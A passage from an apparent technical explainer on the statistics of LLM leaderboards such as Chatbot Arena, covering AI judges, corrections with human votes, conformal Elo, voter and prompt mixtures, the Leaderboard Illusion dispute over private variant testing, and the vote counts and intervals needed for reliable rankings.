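In one test, the AI judges' reliabilities ranged from 3.51 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo to 0.046 for a DeepSeek model. If two models' ratings differ by 0.3, the Kimi judge should prefer the better model 74% of the time, and the DeepSeek judge should prefer it 50.3% of the time.

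To check the margins of error, Xu, Tan and colleagues simulated 500 datasets for each setting. The judge-aware model's 95% intervals contained the true rating about 95% of the time. The ordinary fit's intervals contained it less often, and even less often with more data. The ordinary fit mainly got the size of the gaps between ratings wrong. Because every judge was equally likely to see every pair in these simulations, it would still have ranked the models correctly with enough votes.

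Xu, Tan and colleagues had ten AI judges compare the answers of 20 models in real Chatbot Arena conversations. The Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.970 for the ordinary fit and 0.996 for the judge-aware fit. The judge-aware fit also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, though GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 was far smaller than the margin of error. In another test with six weak judges and two strong ones, the judge-aware fit raised the correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. This is weaker evidence because the reference ranking came from the judge-aware model itself, fitted to all the data.

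This approach's main weakness is that it infers reliability from agreement. For example, four models might give answers that are long and accurate, long and inaccurate, short and accurate, and short and inaccurate. Three judges pick the longer answer 90% of the time, and two pick the more accurate one 90% of the time. Each judge splits evenly when the answers are equal on the criterion it uses. If all the judges compare every pair equally often, the judge-aware fit ranks the models on length alone and gives the two judges that favor accuracy a reliability of zero, because this explains the votes best. It therefore rates the long, inaccurate model as highly as the long, accurate one. An ordinary fit would put the accurate model ahead because it counts all five judges.

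Xu, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for errors that judges share, and that γ_k does not measure correctness. The model can help identify judges that answer almost at random, but checking whether the rest are right requires comparing their answers with people's.

### Correcting AI votes with human votes

A small number of human votes can correct a large number of AI votes. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. An AI judge decides all the comparisons, and people decide a random sample of them. Then

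corrected win rate = H + λ(M_all − M_sample)

H is the win rate according to people, M_sample is the win rate according to the AI judge on the same comparisons, and M_all is the win rate according to the AI judge on all comparisons. The basic version sets λ to 1. The AI judge's average bias appears in both M terms and cancels, so their difference indicates whether the sample happened to favor a model more than the full set did.

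Suppose an AI judge picks A over B in 56% of 10,000 comparisons. People vote on 500 of these, chosen at random, and pick A 51% of the time, while the AI judge picks A in 57% of the same 500. If people and the AI judge agree on 75% of comparisons, the results are:

| Votes used | A's win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 56.0% | ±1.0 |
| Human only | 51.0% | ±4.4 |
| Both, λ = 1 | 50.0% | ±4.4 |
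| Both, λ = 0.5 | 50.5% | ±3.8 |

The AI votes alone give a precise estimate, but its margin of error leaves out the judge's bias. With λ = 1, the combined estimate is no more precise than the human votes alone, because a judge that agrees with people only 75% of the time adds as much noise as it removes. The best λ here is about 0.5, and at that value the 10,000 AI votes make the 500 human votes only as informative as about 660.

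*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses a closely related correction from the study of missing data to calculate how many human ratings a study needs. It recommends collecting more human ratings on the kinds of item where AI ratings predict them poorly. The correction then has to account for the uneven sampling. If people vote only on the easy comparisons and the analyst treats these as a random sample, the corrected figure can still be biased.

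### How many human votes an AI judge can save

Let ρ be the correlation between AI and human verdicts. With unlimited AI votes and the best λ, the variance of the corrected win rate is 1 − ρ² times the variance of the win rate from human votes alone. Halving the number of human votes without losing precision therefore requires a ρ² of 0.5. If both kinds of judge pick each model about half the time, the AI and human judges must agree on 85% of comparisons to reach that value.

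Few judges reach that level on open-ended questions. The eight judges in Kargi and Salinas's study agreed with people 72% to 78% of the time, even with ties excluded. According to Yang, Hu and colleagues, people agreed with one another only 81% to 82% of the time on MT-Bench, so to reach that level a judge would have to predict a person's vote better than another person could.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half (wording follows Kohli's summary). This limit applies most clearly to the newest models, because there may be no stronger model to judge them. These are also the models for which developers most want a cheap evaluation. The implications for preference votes are less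 clear, since "more capable" would have to mean better at predicting what people like.

### Conformal Elo

In June 2026, Kargi and Salinas proposed a method for predicting the rating that people would give a new model, using human votes on earlier models but none on the new one.

An AI judge first scores each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, in both orders. The average difference in score, s, becomes a probability:

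P(people prefer A) = σ(βs)

The value of β comes from human votes on other models. With β = 0.5, a two-point lead in score for A counts as 73% of a win, and a quarter-point lead as 53%. Using these fractions instead of whole wins in the Bradley–Terry fit reduced the average error across the eight judges from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points.

The AI judges picked the stronger model more consistently than people did, so counting their preferences as whole wins exaggerated the gaps between models. Most of the improvement seems to come from shrinking those gaps. Counting every win as 75% of a win, whatever the difference in score, worked equally well, but Kargi and Salinas could tell that 75% was the best figure only after seeing the results.

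The second step adds a margin of error. For each earlier model, they divide the gap between its AI-derived and human ratings by the standard error of the AI-derived one. With 27 earlier models and a target of 90%, they take the 26th smallest of these ratios, q. The interval for the new model is

AI-derived rating ± q × its standard error

The guarantee assumes that the new model is like a random draw from the same population as the other 27. Its ratio is then equally likely to take any of the 28 places in the combined order, so the chance that it is no larger than q is at least 26/28, or about 93%. This holds whatever the shape of the errors, and even if the judge is biased, since bias just makes the intervals wider. But the guarantee is an average over models, so coverage may be below 90% for a particular kind, such as the strongest.

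On 28 held-out models, with five random splits for each judge, the intervals contained the human rating between 92.1% and 96.4% of the time, depending on the judge. But the intervals were typically 74 Elo points wide for the best judge and 143 for the worst, compared with the 34 points between first and fifteenth place on Arena. The method could place a new model in roughly the right part of the leaderboard but couldn't identify the best of the leading models.

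The guarantee also depends on the new model resembling the earlier ones. When Kargi and Salinas applied the value of q from one set of Arena votes to a newer set with more recent models, coverage was 71.2% instead of the intended 90%. Recalculating q from human ratings in the newer set raised coverage to 94.0%. In a separate test on models that arrived later within the newer set, coverage averaged 93.0%, so recent calibration data may be enough for a while. A developer still needs fresh human votes from time to time, even if none of them are on the new model.

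## Which voters, prompts, opponents and results are counted

A rating is an average over the people who voted, the prompts they sent and the opponents the model met. If any of these changes, the rating can change while the model stays the same. A published rating may also be the best of several attempts, which makes it too high on average.

### A near-tie that describes nobody

Suppose programmers pick model A over model B 75% of the time, and novelists pick B over A 75% of the time. Each group has a clear favourite, with a lead of 191 Elo points. If programmers cast 52% of the votes, A's win rate is

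0.52 × 0.75 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.51

which gives A a lead of seven points. The leaderboard suggests that the choice hardly matters, when it matters a great deal to both groups. If the programmers' share drops to 48%, A wins 49% of the votes and B leads by seven points, although nobody has changed their mind. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because 51% is an accurate average.

The same arithmetic applies if everyone has the same taste but A is better at code and B at fiction. The mix of prompts then decides which model ranks first, and that mix has changed on Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. When Arena began counting votes from direct chats in May 2026, it noted that the new votes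 brought in longer and harder prompts and more coding.

Shifts of this size can change a model's rating noticeably. If a model beats its rival on 64% of coding prompts and 36% of all others, raising the share of coding prompts from 50% to 60% moves it from a tie to a lead of about 20 Elo points.

### Do people really disagree this much?

Two studies from 2026 conclude that the overall ranking suits hardly anyone. Both probably overstate the problem, because small samples produce different rankings even for people with identical tastes.

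Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties from Arena, covering 52 models and 116 languages. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance of winning in only about a tenth of them. They also report that 72% of the decisive votes cancelled out, each offset by an opposing vote on the same two models.

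The cancelled votes are poor evidence of differing groups. If every person on Earth had the same 64% chance of preferring A to B, 36 votes in every 100 would go to B and cancel 36 of A's, so 72% of the votes would cancel. Moondra and colleagues also put the top model's chance of beating the fiftieth at 53%, based on a gap of 50 Elo points. The correct figure for that gap is 57%. (Using *e* in the Elo formula where it should have 10 gives 53%.)

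They then fitted separate ratings to 388 groups of votes, divided by language, language family, task and combinations of these. Within language groups, the ratings were about a hundred times as spread out as in the overall ranking. They interpret this wider spread as strong agreement among people who share a language. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, ranked last of 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

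Much of that spread could be noise. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, while a ranking of 52 models has 51 gaps to estimate. With so few votes, the fit can match nearly all the votes by pushing ratings towards infinity. In one Italian group, a Llama 4 model had beaten a GPT-4.1 model and o3 had beaten an Amazon model, but no votes compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The fit still ranked all four in a single order. Moondra and colleagues also tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, which makes small groups' rankings look more accurate than they are.

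Random groups of votes showed less spread than language groups. This is evidence of real differences between languages if the random groups were as small as the language groups. But the ten task categories, which are much larger groups, gave results close to the overall ranking.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. Users' Bradley–Terry rankings had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking. With Elo, the average was 0.43.

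Users' tastes were the same in both calculations, so the difference between 0.04 and 0.43 must come from the method. Even the higher figure may mostly reflect a lack of data. An average user sent 59 queries, or about six votes per model. The standard error of a rating based on n votes against equal opponents is about 347/√n Elo points, which is 142 points for six votes. Suppose the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points and every user agrees with them completely. The expected correlation between one user's ratings and the true ones is then

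100 / √(100² + 142²) = 0.58

If a user with only 25 votes agreed completely with the overall ranking, the correlation could still be only 0.41, so an average of 0.43 is not far from complete agreement. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed from zero, but it would be more informative to compare them with those of simulated users who all share the overall ranking.

They also predicted each user's ratings from the topics and style of the user's prompts. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with predicting the average rating for everyone. However, the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers chose their model's design by how well it did on those same 18, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

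People surely differ in what they want from an AI model, but these studies don't show how much of the disagreement between rankings would remain with more votes per person or per language.

### Category rankings, weights and mixtures

The simplest remedy is to publish a ranking for each kind of prompt. In November 2025, Arena added a leaderboard for expert-level prompts and eight for occupational fields, including medicine, law and software. A lawyer can learn more from the legal ranking than from the overall one, but each category has fewer votes. Expert prompts make up 5.5% of the total, so their margins of error are about four times as wide as those in the overall ranking. Arena finds that these prompts separate models more sharply, which partly offsets the wider margins.

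Small groups can also borrow information from the whole. Write u_i for model i's overall rating and v_ig for its adjustment in group g:

log-odds that i beats j in group g = (u_i + v_ig) − (u_j + v_jg)

A ridge penalty keeps a group's adjustments near zero unless its votes clearly support larger ones. A language with 50 votes then gets a ranking close to the overall one, while a language with 50,000 votes can have a different ranking.

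Reweighting keeps a single ranking but changes whom it represents. Each vote is weighted by its group's target share divided by the group's actual share. Suppose a publisher's staff are 30% programmers and 70% novelists, but programmers cast 52% of the votes and novelists 48%. A programmer's vote then counts as 0.30/0.52 = 0.58 and a novelist's as 0.70/0.48 = 1.46. A's win rate falls to 40%, and B leads by 70 points. Reweighting makes the result less precise, since 10,000 votes weighted this way carry about as much information as 8,400 unweighted ones. It also requires knowing each voter's group.

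Arena's own weights, which count common pairings for less, balance the opponents but not the voters.

If the site hasn't recorded the groups, a mixture model can try to infer them:

P(i beats j) = Σ π_g σ(u_ig − u_jg)

The sum runs over the groups, π_g is the share of voters in group g, and u_ig is model i's rating in that group. Software estimates the shares and ratings together, but the analyst has to choose the number of groups.

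A mixture model also needs several votes from each person. With one vote each, a 51% win rate for A could come from programmers and novelists who disagree or from a single group that can hardly tell the models apart. If each person votes twice on A and B, their two votes agree 62.5% of the time when there are two groups (0.75² + 0.25²), but only 50% of the time when everyone is indifferent. The dataset that Moondra and colleagues used doesn't identify voters, so nobody can run this check on it.

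Their own proposal is a "portfolio" of several rankings. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner a high enough probability of winning, and a portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. This doesn't show that there are five kinds of user, because any ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote between models with sufficiently different ratings, no matter who voted. A portfolio is useful only to readers who know in advance which ranking to follow.

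### Copies and missing opponents

The pool of opponents can change a ranking, as the pool of voters can. This happens when the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong, as an earlier section showed.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 75%. These preferences contain no cycle, and A beats both rivals. With voters' preferences fixed, the ranking of A and B still depends on what happens to C:

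| Votes in the fit | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers on every pair | A leads B by 12 points |
| The same, after an identical copy of C joins | B leads A by 19 points |
| A tenth as many votes on A–B as on each other pair | B leads A by 85 points |
| Ten times as many votes on A–B as on each other pair | A leads B by 62 points |

Adding a copy of C puts B ahead because B's strong record against C now counts twice. The third row could arise if the site seldom paired A with B. The last row could arise if the site withdrew C early but kept pairing A with B.

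Some rating methods, such as the maximal lotteries described earlier, are unaffected by copies of a model. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a rating should also ignore redundant prompts, and that game-theoretic methods can ignore both. Ignoring repeated prompts is harder to justify than ignoring repeated models. If thousands of people ask for help with a cover letter, a ranking of everyday usefulness should arguably count that task thousands of times.

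Copies of a model can help its developer even when the Bradley–Terry formula is true, because each copy gets its own random set of votes. A developer with five copies has five chances of a lucky rating. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the "lottery ticket" effect in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. In simulations based on Arena data, they found that one or a few copies could substantially improve the rank of some models.

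Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models. If the votes contradict the developer's order, all the models involved receive the lowest of their ratings. Suppose a developer submits two copies and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 scores 1,505 and copy 2 scores 1,493, both keep their ratings. If the scores come out the other way round, both copies get 1,493. Either way, the developer's best rating is the one that copy 1 earned by itself, so the second copy gains it almost nothing. (It can still slightly affect the ratings of other models.)

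The rule penalises a developer who honestly misjudges which of its models people will prefer. But in simulations by Hays and colleagues, it made the overall ranking more accurate even when developers made some mistakes.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

Developers can gain a similar advantage by testing several versions in private and publishing only one. This practice was the main subject of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., spring 2025). Singh and colleagues are mostly researchers at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

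*The Leaderboard Illusion* identified private models by collecting 5,864 comparisons from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and asking the unnamed models who had made them. It attributed ten private variants to Google, seven to Amazon and 27 to Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on the leaderboard for questions about images. These counts are estimates, because models can be wrong about who made them. The abstract of the paper's conference version keeps the figure of 27 but doesn't name Meta.

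Singh and colleagues argued that only a few favoured developers knew they could test many variants, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said that all developers could submit as many variants as they liked, within the site's capacity, and that large laboratories submitted more because they developed more models. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine variants since January 2025. According to The Decoder, LMArena also argued that helping developers suit the preferences of millions of people is a good thing.

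The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues found that a single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for the non-profit Allen AI was 3.4%. These are each developer's highest daily share, from samples of roughly 150 comparisons a day, so chance inflates them somewhat, but not enough to explain a tenfold difference. LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

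Over the whole period, Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. LMArena disputed a claim that open models had received only 8.8%, putting the figure at 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about definitions. The paper's current figure of 8.9% covers fully open-source models, while another 29.7% went to models with public weights but more restrictive licences. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure.

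Data from the site could help a developer because some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, these versions had win rates of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% against Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not improve.

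LMArena correctly pointed out that the 112% gain was on Arena-Hard, which uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, and not on Arena itself. The figure therefore doesn't predict how people would vote. The experiment does suggest, though, that a model can get much better at Arena-style prompts without becoming more capable in general.

Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models as retired in practice, because they averaged ten or fewer comparisons in March and April 2025, while Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired. The retired share was 80% for proprietary models and 88–89% for open ones. A retired model keeps the rating it earned on old prompts, often against old opponents. In a simulation with four models, where prompts moved from one task to another, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the order of the rest. Singh and colleagues chose the win rates (one model beat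 another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second), so the simulation shows only that a withdrawal can change the ranking. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

### How much luck is worth

Suppose a developer tests N variants that are all equally good and publishes the one with the highest rating. The published rating is too high by an average of

σ × m_N

where σ is the standard error of one rating and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. After 3,000 votes, σ is 347/√3,000, or about 6.3 Elo points. For 27 variants m_N is 2.00, and for 50 it is 2.25.

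| Estimate of the boost from luck | 27 variants | 50 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum, no ties | 12.7 points | 14.3 points |
| Expected maximum, a fifth of votes tied | 11.3 points | 12.8 points |
| Approximation used by Singh and colleagues | 16.3 points | 17.7 points |
| LMArena's simulation | | about 11 points |

Singh and colleagues replaced m_N with √(2 ln N), which is always somewhat too large for samples of this size. Ties also lower the estimate, because counting them as half-wins makes the results less random. With these corrections, the two sides nearly agree on the boost for equally good variants. LMArena calls a boost of this size minimal, but 11 points is more than the seven-point gap between first and second place on Arena in November 2026.

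The larger claimed gains are for variants that differ in quality. One plot showed a gain of about 100 points, but LMArena objected in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that this number depended entirely on how much the researchers had assumed the variants to differ. Singh and colleagues now report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, which still depends on that assumption.

The note also argues that differences in quality aren't a bias, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model. The arithmetic largely supports this. If the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner's measured rating will be about 42 points above the average variant's. 38 of those points are a real advantage with Arena's voters and only four are luck, so the published rating is nearly accurate for the model it describes.

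It can still mislead readers who use it to compare developers. A company that tests 27 variants on Arena's voters will probably publish a model those voters like more than one from a company that tests a single variant, even if the two companies' typical models are equally good. The selected variant's 38 points may come from a friendlier tone as easily as from better answers.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on Arena itself. They submitted the same model twice under different names and got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, and a 17-point difference is ordinary noise when each margin is about 20 points. But the boost comes from choosing the higher of two such ratings, which here would add about six points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

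A milder form of the problem affects leaderboards without private testing, because the top score is usually partly due to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. The correction to the top score exceeded one percentage point on seven of them, and the leading group contained more than one model on 12.

### What Arena changed

The boost from luck fades as new votes arrive, as LMArena said. How quickly depends on whether the old votes stay in the calculation. If they do, an 11-point boost after 3,000 votes shrinks to

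11 × 3,000 / (3,000 + fresh votes)

The boost falls to 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and 1.1 after 27,000. If the rating uses only votes cast after the developer chose its variant, the boost disappears immediately, although the margin of error is wider at first.

Arena had already announced a policy update on 8 April 2025, after confusion over Llama 4 (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's rating as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. On 18 September 2025, Arena introduced a broader rule, under which any model it tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" tag until it has enough fresh votes. The tag warns readers but doesn't correct the rating. Arena can rate a model using only recent votes, as it did for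 Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards in July 2026.

Arena introduced its filter on arbitrary voters the day before the tag. Arbitrary votes pull every win rate towards 50%, so if a tenth of voters click at random, a true lead of 100 points shrinks to about 90. Some people also try to manipulate rankings. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes defences such as bot protection and limits on how fast people can vote.

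Such a filter has to distinguish random voters from people with unusual tastes. If novelists cast only a tenth of the votes in the earlier example, A leads B by 147 points. A filter that removed everyone who usually disagreed with the majority would discard the novelists and raise the lead to 191 points. Checking whether a voter's choices are consistent with one another is safer than checking whether they match the majority's.

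## How many votes a ranking needs

A site's ratings come from a limited number of votes, so another batch of votes would have given slightly different ratings, even if the site has the right voters, prompts and opponents. This variation is called sampling error. For a single pair of models, its size depends only on the number of votes and how evenly they split.

### One pair of models

Suppose A and B meet n times and A wins each vote with probability p. A's observed win rate varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The rating gap is the log-odds of p, which changes 1/[p(1 − p)] times as fast as p does. Multiplying the two gives

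standard error of the gap = 1/√(n p(1 − p))

When the votes between two models split evenly, the standard error of their estimated rating gap is 2/√n in log-odds, or 347/√n Elo points, where n is the number of votes. After 1,000 votes the standard error is 11 points, so the 95% interval is about ±21.5 points. The estimate is less precise when the votes are lopsided. If one model wins 90% of 1,000 votes, the interval is ±36 points.

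To plan a study, we also need its power, the chance of finding a significant difference when there is one. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving 2.80 × 347/√n = 10 shows that detecting a 10-point gap takes about 9,500 votes.

| True gap | Expected win rate | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 51.0% | 19,300 | 25,900 |
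| 10 points | 51.4% | 9,500 | 12,700 |
| 34 points | 54.9% | 820 | 1,100 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 100 | 130 |

The 7-point gap is between first and second place on Arena in November 2026, and the 34-point gap is between first and fifteenth. The table counts only votes that pick a winner. If a fifth of votes are ties, the site needs a quarter more votes than the table shows.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the same rule for 90% power as n ≈ 2.63/δ², where δ is the win rate minus one half. Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In one example, a 56% win rate in 50 votes implies a study of 731 votes. But the margin of error with 50 votes is 14 percentage points, and if the true win rate is 51%, the study needs 26,300 votes. Planning for the smallest gap that would matter seems safer.

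Lee also warns against reading an inconclusive result as proof that two models are equal. Among Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6% had win rates between 40% and 60%. Near-ties are probably more common at the top of a leaderboard, since Lee's figure includes many pairs of very unequal models.

### A network of opponents

Ratings also use indirect evidence. Suppose A and B have never been compared directly, but each has 1,000 votes against C, split evenly. The gap between A and B is the sum of two measured gaps, so its variance (the square of the standard error) is twice as large, and the interval is ±30 points. This indirect estimate is as precise as one from 500 direct votes. Adding 1,000 direct votes between A and B brings the equivalent total to 1,500 and narrows the interval to ±18 points. Ten shared opponents like C would provide as much precision as 5,000 direct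 votes.

Variances combine across pairs of models the way resistances combine in an electrical network. If each pair is treated as a resistor with resistance 1/[n p(1 − p)], where n is the number of votes on that pair and p is the probability that one model beats the other, the variance of the fitted gap between any two models is the total resistance between them in the network.

If two models each have m votes, spread over many well-measured and similar opponents, the standard error of their gap is about 491/√m Elo points. Arena's 9.2 million text votes average about 43,000 per model, which would give an interval of ±4.6 points on the gap if the votes were independent. But new models have far fewer votes. Two models measured as seven points apart need about 19,000 votes each before that gap is significant.

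A model can have many votes and still have an uncertain rating. Suppose a new model has 10,000 votes, all against one opponent, and that opponent has only 100 votes against the other models. The rating gap between the new model and its opponent is known to within 7 points, but the gap between the new model and the other models is known only to within 68 points.

An interval for a single rating also depends on the reference point. If the analyst fixes one model's rating at 1,000, that model has no margin of error, and its uncertainty moves into the other models' intervals. Fang and colleagues cite a recommendation to make the ratings sum to zero instead, which keeps the variances small. To compare two models, the analyst should use the standard error of the gap between their ratings, which doesn't depend on the reference point. It equals √(V_A + V_B − 2C), where V_A and V_B are the variances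 of the two ratings and C is their covariance.

### Bootstrap and sandwich intervals

The formulas above assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true. Two common methods manage without that assumption.

The bootstrap draws a new dataset of the same size from the recorded votes, with replacement, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst refits the ratings, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of each model's ratings as its interval. The method works badly for models with few losses. If a model has 13 wins and one loss, about 35% of the new datasets leave out the loss, and the model's fitted rating is then infinite unless the analyst regularises the fit.

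The sandwich method uses a formula:

covariance of the ratings = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

H measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, and G measures how much the votes scatter around the fit. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, G and H are about equal and the sandwich formula reduces to H⁻¹, the usual result. But if a fifth of votes are ties, entered as half-wins, the results scatter less than wins and losses would. For closely matched models, H⁻¹ then overstates the standard errors by about 12%, while the sandwich formula gives the correct values.

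LMArena has replaced the bootstrap with a direct formula in its ranking program, mainly for speed. Both methods estimate the uncertainty in the best-fitting ratings for a particular schedule, so in the earlier five-player case they would give narrow intervals around ratings that put the players in the wrong order. In their usual form, both also assume that the votes are independent.

### Votes from the same user, prompt or debate

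Votes from the same person tend to err in the same direction. Let ρ be the correlation between two votes in the same cluster, such as one user's votes, and let m be the number of votes per cluster. The variance is then larger than independent votes would give by a factor called the design effect, which is also the divisor in Kish's formula for correlated judges:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose 500 people cast 20 votes each on the same two models, with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 2.9, so the 10,000 votes carry as much information as about 3,450 independent ones, and the true interval is 1.7 times as wide as the reported one.

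When clusters differ in size, m is an average weighted towards the large ones (the sum of the squared sizes divided by the total number of votes). If 9,000 people vote once and ten enthusiasts vote 100 times each, m is 10.9, although the average person votes only 1.1 times. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is about 2, so the dataset holds about half as much information as the same number of independent votes, even though the ten enthusiasts cast only a tenth of the votes.

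The problem can be much worse when many people judge the same material. Suppose 100 people judge each of 50 debates, with ρ = 0.2. If one debater makes a bad slip, that side loses votes across the whole audience. The design effect is 20.8, so the 5,000 judgements are worth about 240 independent ones. An unlimited audience for the same 50 debates would only raise this to 250, so money for extra judges would be better spent on extra debates. Asking an AI judge to repeat the same comparison ten times is an extreme case, because ρ may be close to 1.

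The analyst can correct the intervals by resampling whole clusters of votes, grouped by user, prompt or debate, in the bootstrap. The sandwich formula has an equivalent correction, which adds up each cluster's contributions before measuring the scatter. Both methods require the dataset to record which votes belong together. If users and prompts both recur, the analysis needs to allow for both.

### From ratings to ranks

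A model's rank depends on every other model's rating, so an interval for its rating doesn't directly give an interval for its rank. In January 2026, Arena began to publish two figures for each model. The raw rank is the model's place when the site sorts by rating. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the model could plausibly have:

best rank = 1 + number of other models whose intervals lie entirely above this model's
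worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper ends exceed this model's lower end

LMArena's announcement of Arena-Rank includes ratings for the top ten models in a dataset from July 2025. Applying the rule to those ten gives the following results for four of them:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124 | 1,118–1,131 | 1 | 1 |
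| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1,098 | 1,082–1,114 | 2 | 2–6 |
| o3 | 1,079 | 1,073–1,086 | 4 | 2–9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 1,067 | 1,059–1,075 | 9 | 4–10 |

The spread is a clear improvement on the earlier rule, which reported only the best rank and would have put Llama 4 Maverick in fourth place even though it had the ninth-highest rating. However, Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can mislead. The spreads of the March preview (2–6) and Llama 4 Maverick (4–10) overlap, but their rating intervals are well apart, so the preview is very probably the better model.

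The rule also has a weakness because its intervals are set for one model at a time. Klein, Wright and Wieczorek (2020), in *A joint confidence region for an overall ranking of populations*, prove that this way of counting covers all the true ranks with 95% probability if the intervals cover all the true ratings with 95% probability. In LMArena's published example, each interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 95% coverage for each model separately. With 427 models, about 21 intervals should miss the true rating. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their interval-based ranking technically needed a correction for this. The simple Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of models, which makes every interval almost twice as wide for 427 models.

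The rank spreads are more reliable than those 21 misses suggest, because requiring two intervals not to overlap is a strict test. For two equally precise ratings, the gap must be 3.92 standard errors of a single rating, compared with 2.77 in an ordinary test of the difference. Among five equally good models with equally precise ratings, the rule wrongly separates at least one pair just under 5% of the time. With 20 such models, the rate rises to about 37%. Arena's spreads therefore don't guarantee joint coverage, and the true error rate depends on how many models are nearly tied.

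Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, work with the differences between ratings instead. To find the possible ranks of model *j*, they construct an interval for the gap between *j* and each rival, wide enough that all the intervals contain the true gaps at once with 95% probability. If *a* intervals show a rival ahead of *j* and *b* show a rival behind, *j*'s rank among *M* models lies between *a* + 1 and *M* − *b*.

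A simulation determines the width of the intervals. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), a software package for this method, draws random errors with the estimated covariances, finds the largest error in any gap, measured in standard errors, and repeats. The 95th percentile of these largest errors replaces 1.96. The program considers only the gaps that involve a given model when computing an interval for that model's rank, but every pair when computing intervals for all the ranks at once.

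The two can give different answers. In LMArena's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the March preview by 26 points. The standard error of the gap is about 8.7 points if the two estimates are independent, so the lead is 2.99 standard errors. Someone who only wants to know Gemini's rank among the ten needs nine comparisons, for which the Bonferroni threshold is 2.77, so Gemini is first. Someone who wants the whole order needs 45 comparisons and a threshold of 3.26, and Gemini could then be first or second. (The simulated threshold would be slightly lower, about 3.16 if all ratings were equally precise, with the same result.)

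Mogstad and colleagues find that Klein and colleagues' intervals are generally much wider than their own. They also show that bootstrapping the ranks themselves is unsafe. If 100 models are exactly tied for first place, they all have a true rank of 1, but in the resampled data a typical model can rank anywhere from 1 to 100 and rarely comes first.

Correcting for many comparisons raises the number of votes a ranking needs. The 15 leading models on Arena form 105 pairs. With a Bonferroni correction over those pairs, detecting a 10-point gap with 80% power takes the equivalent of 22,700 direct votes instead of 9,500.

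### Looking repeatedly at live data

A 95% interval is meant for results checked once, after a number of votes chosen in advance. Arena's votes keep arriving, so a developer can check the leaderboard daily and announce first place on the day its model reaches the top. Each check is another chance for a temporary lead to appear significant.

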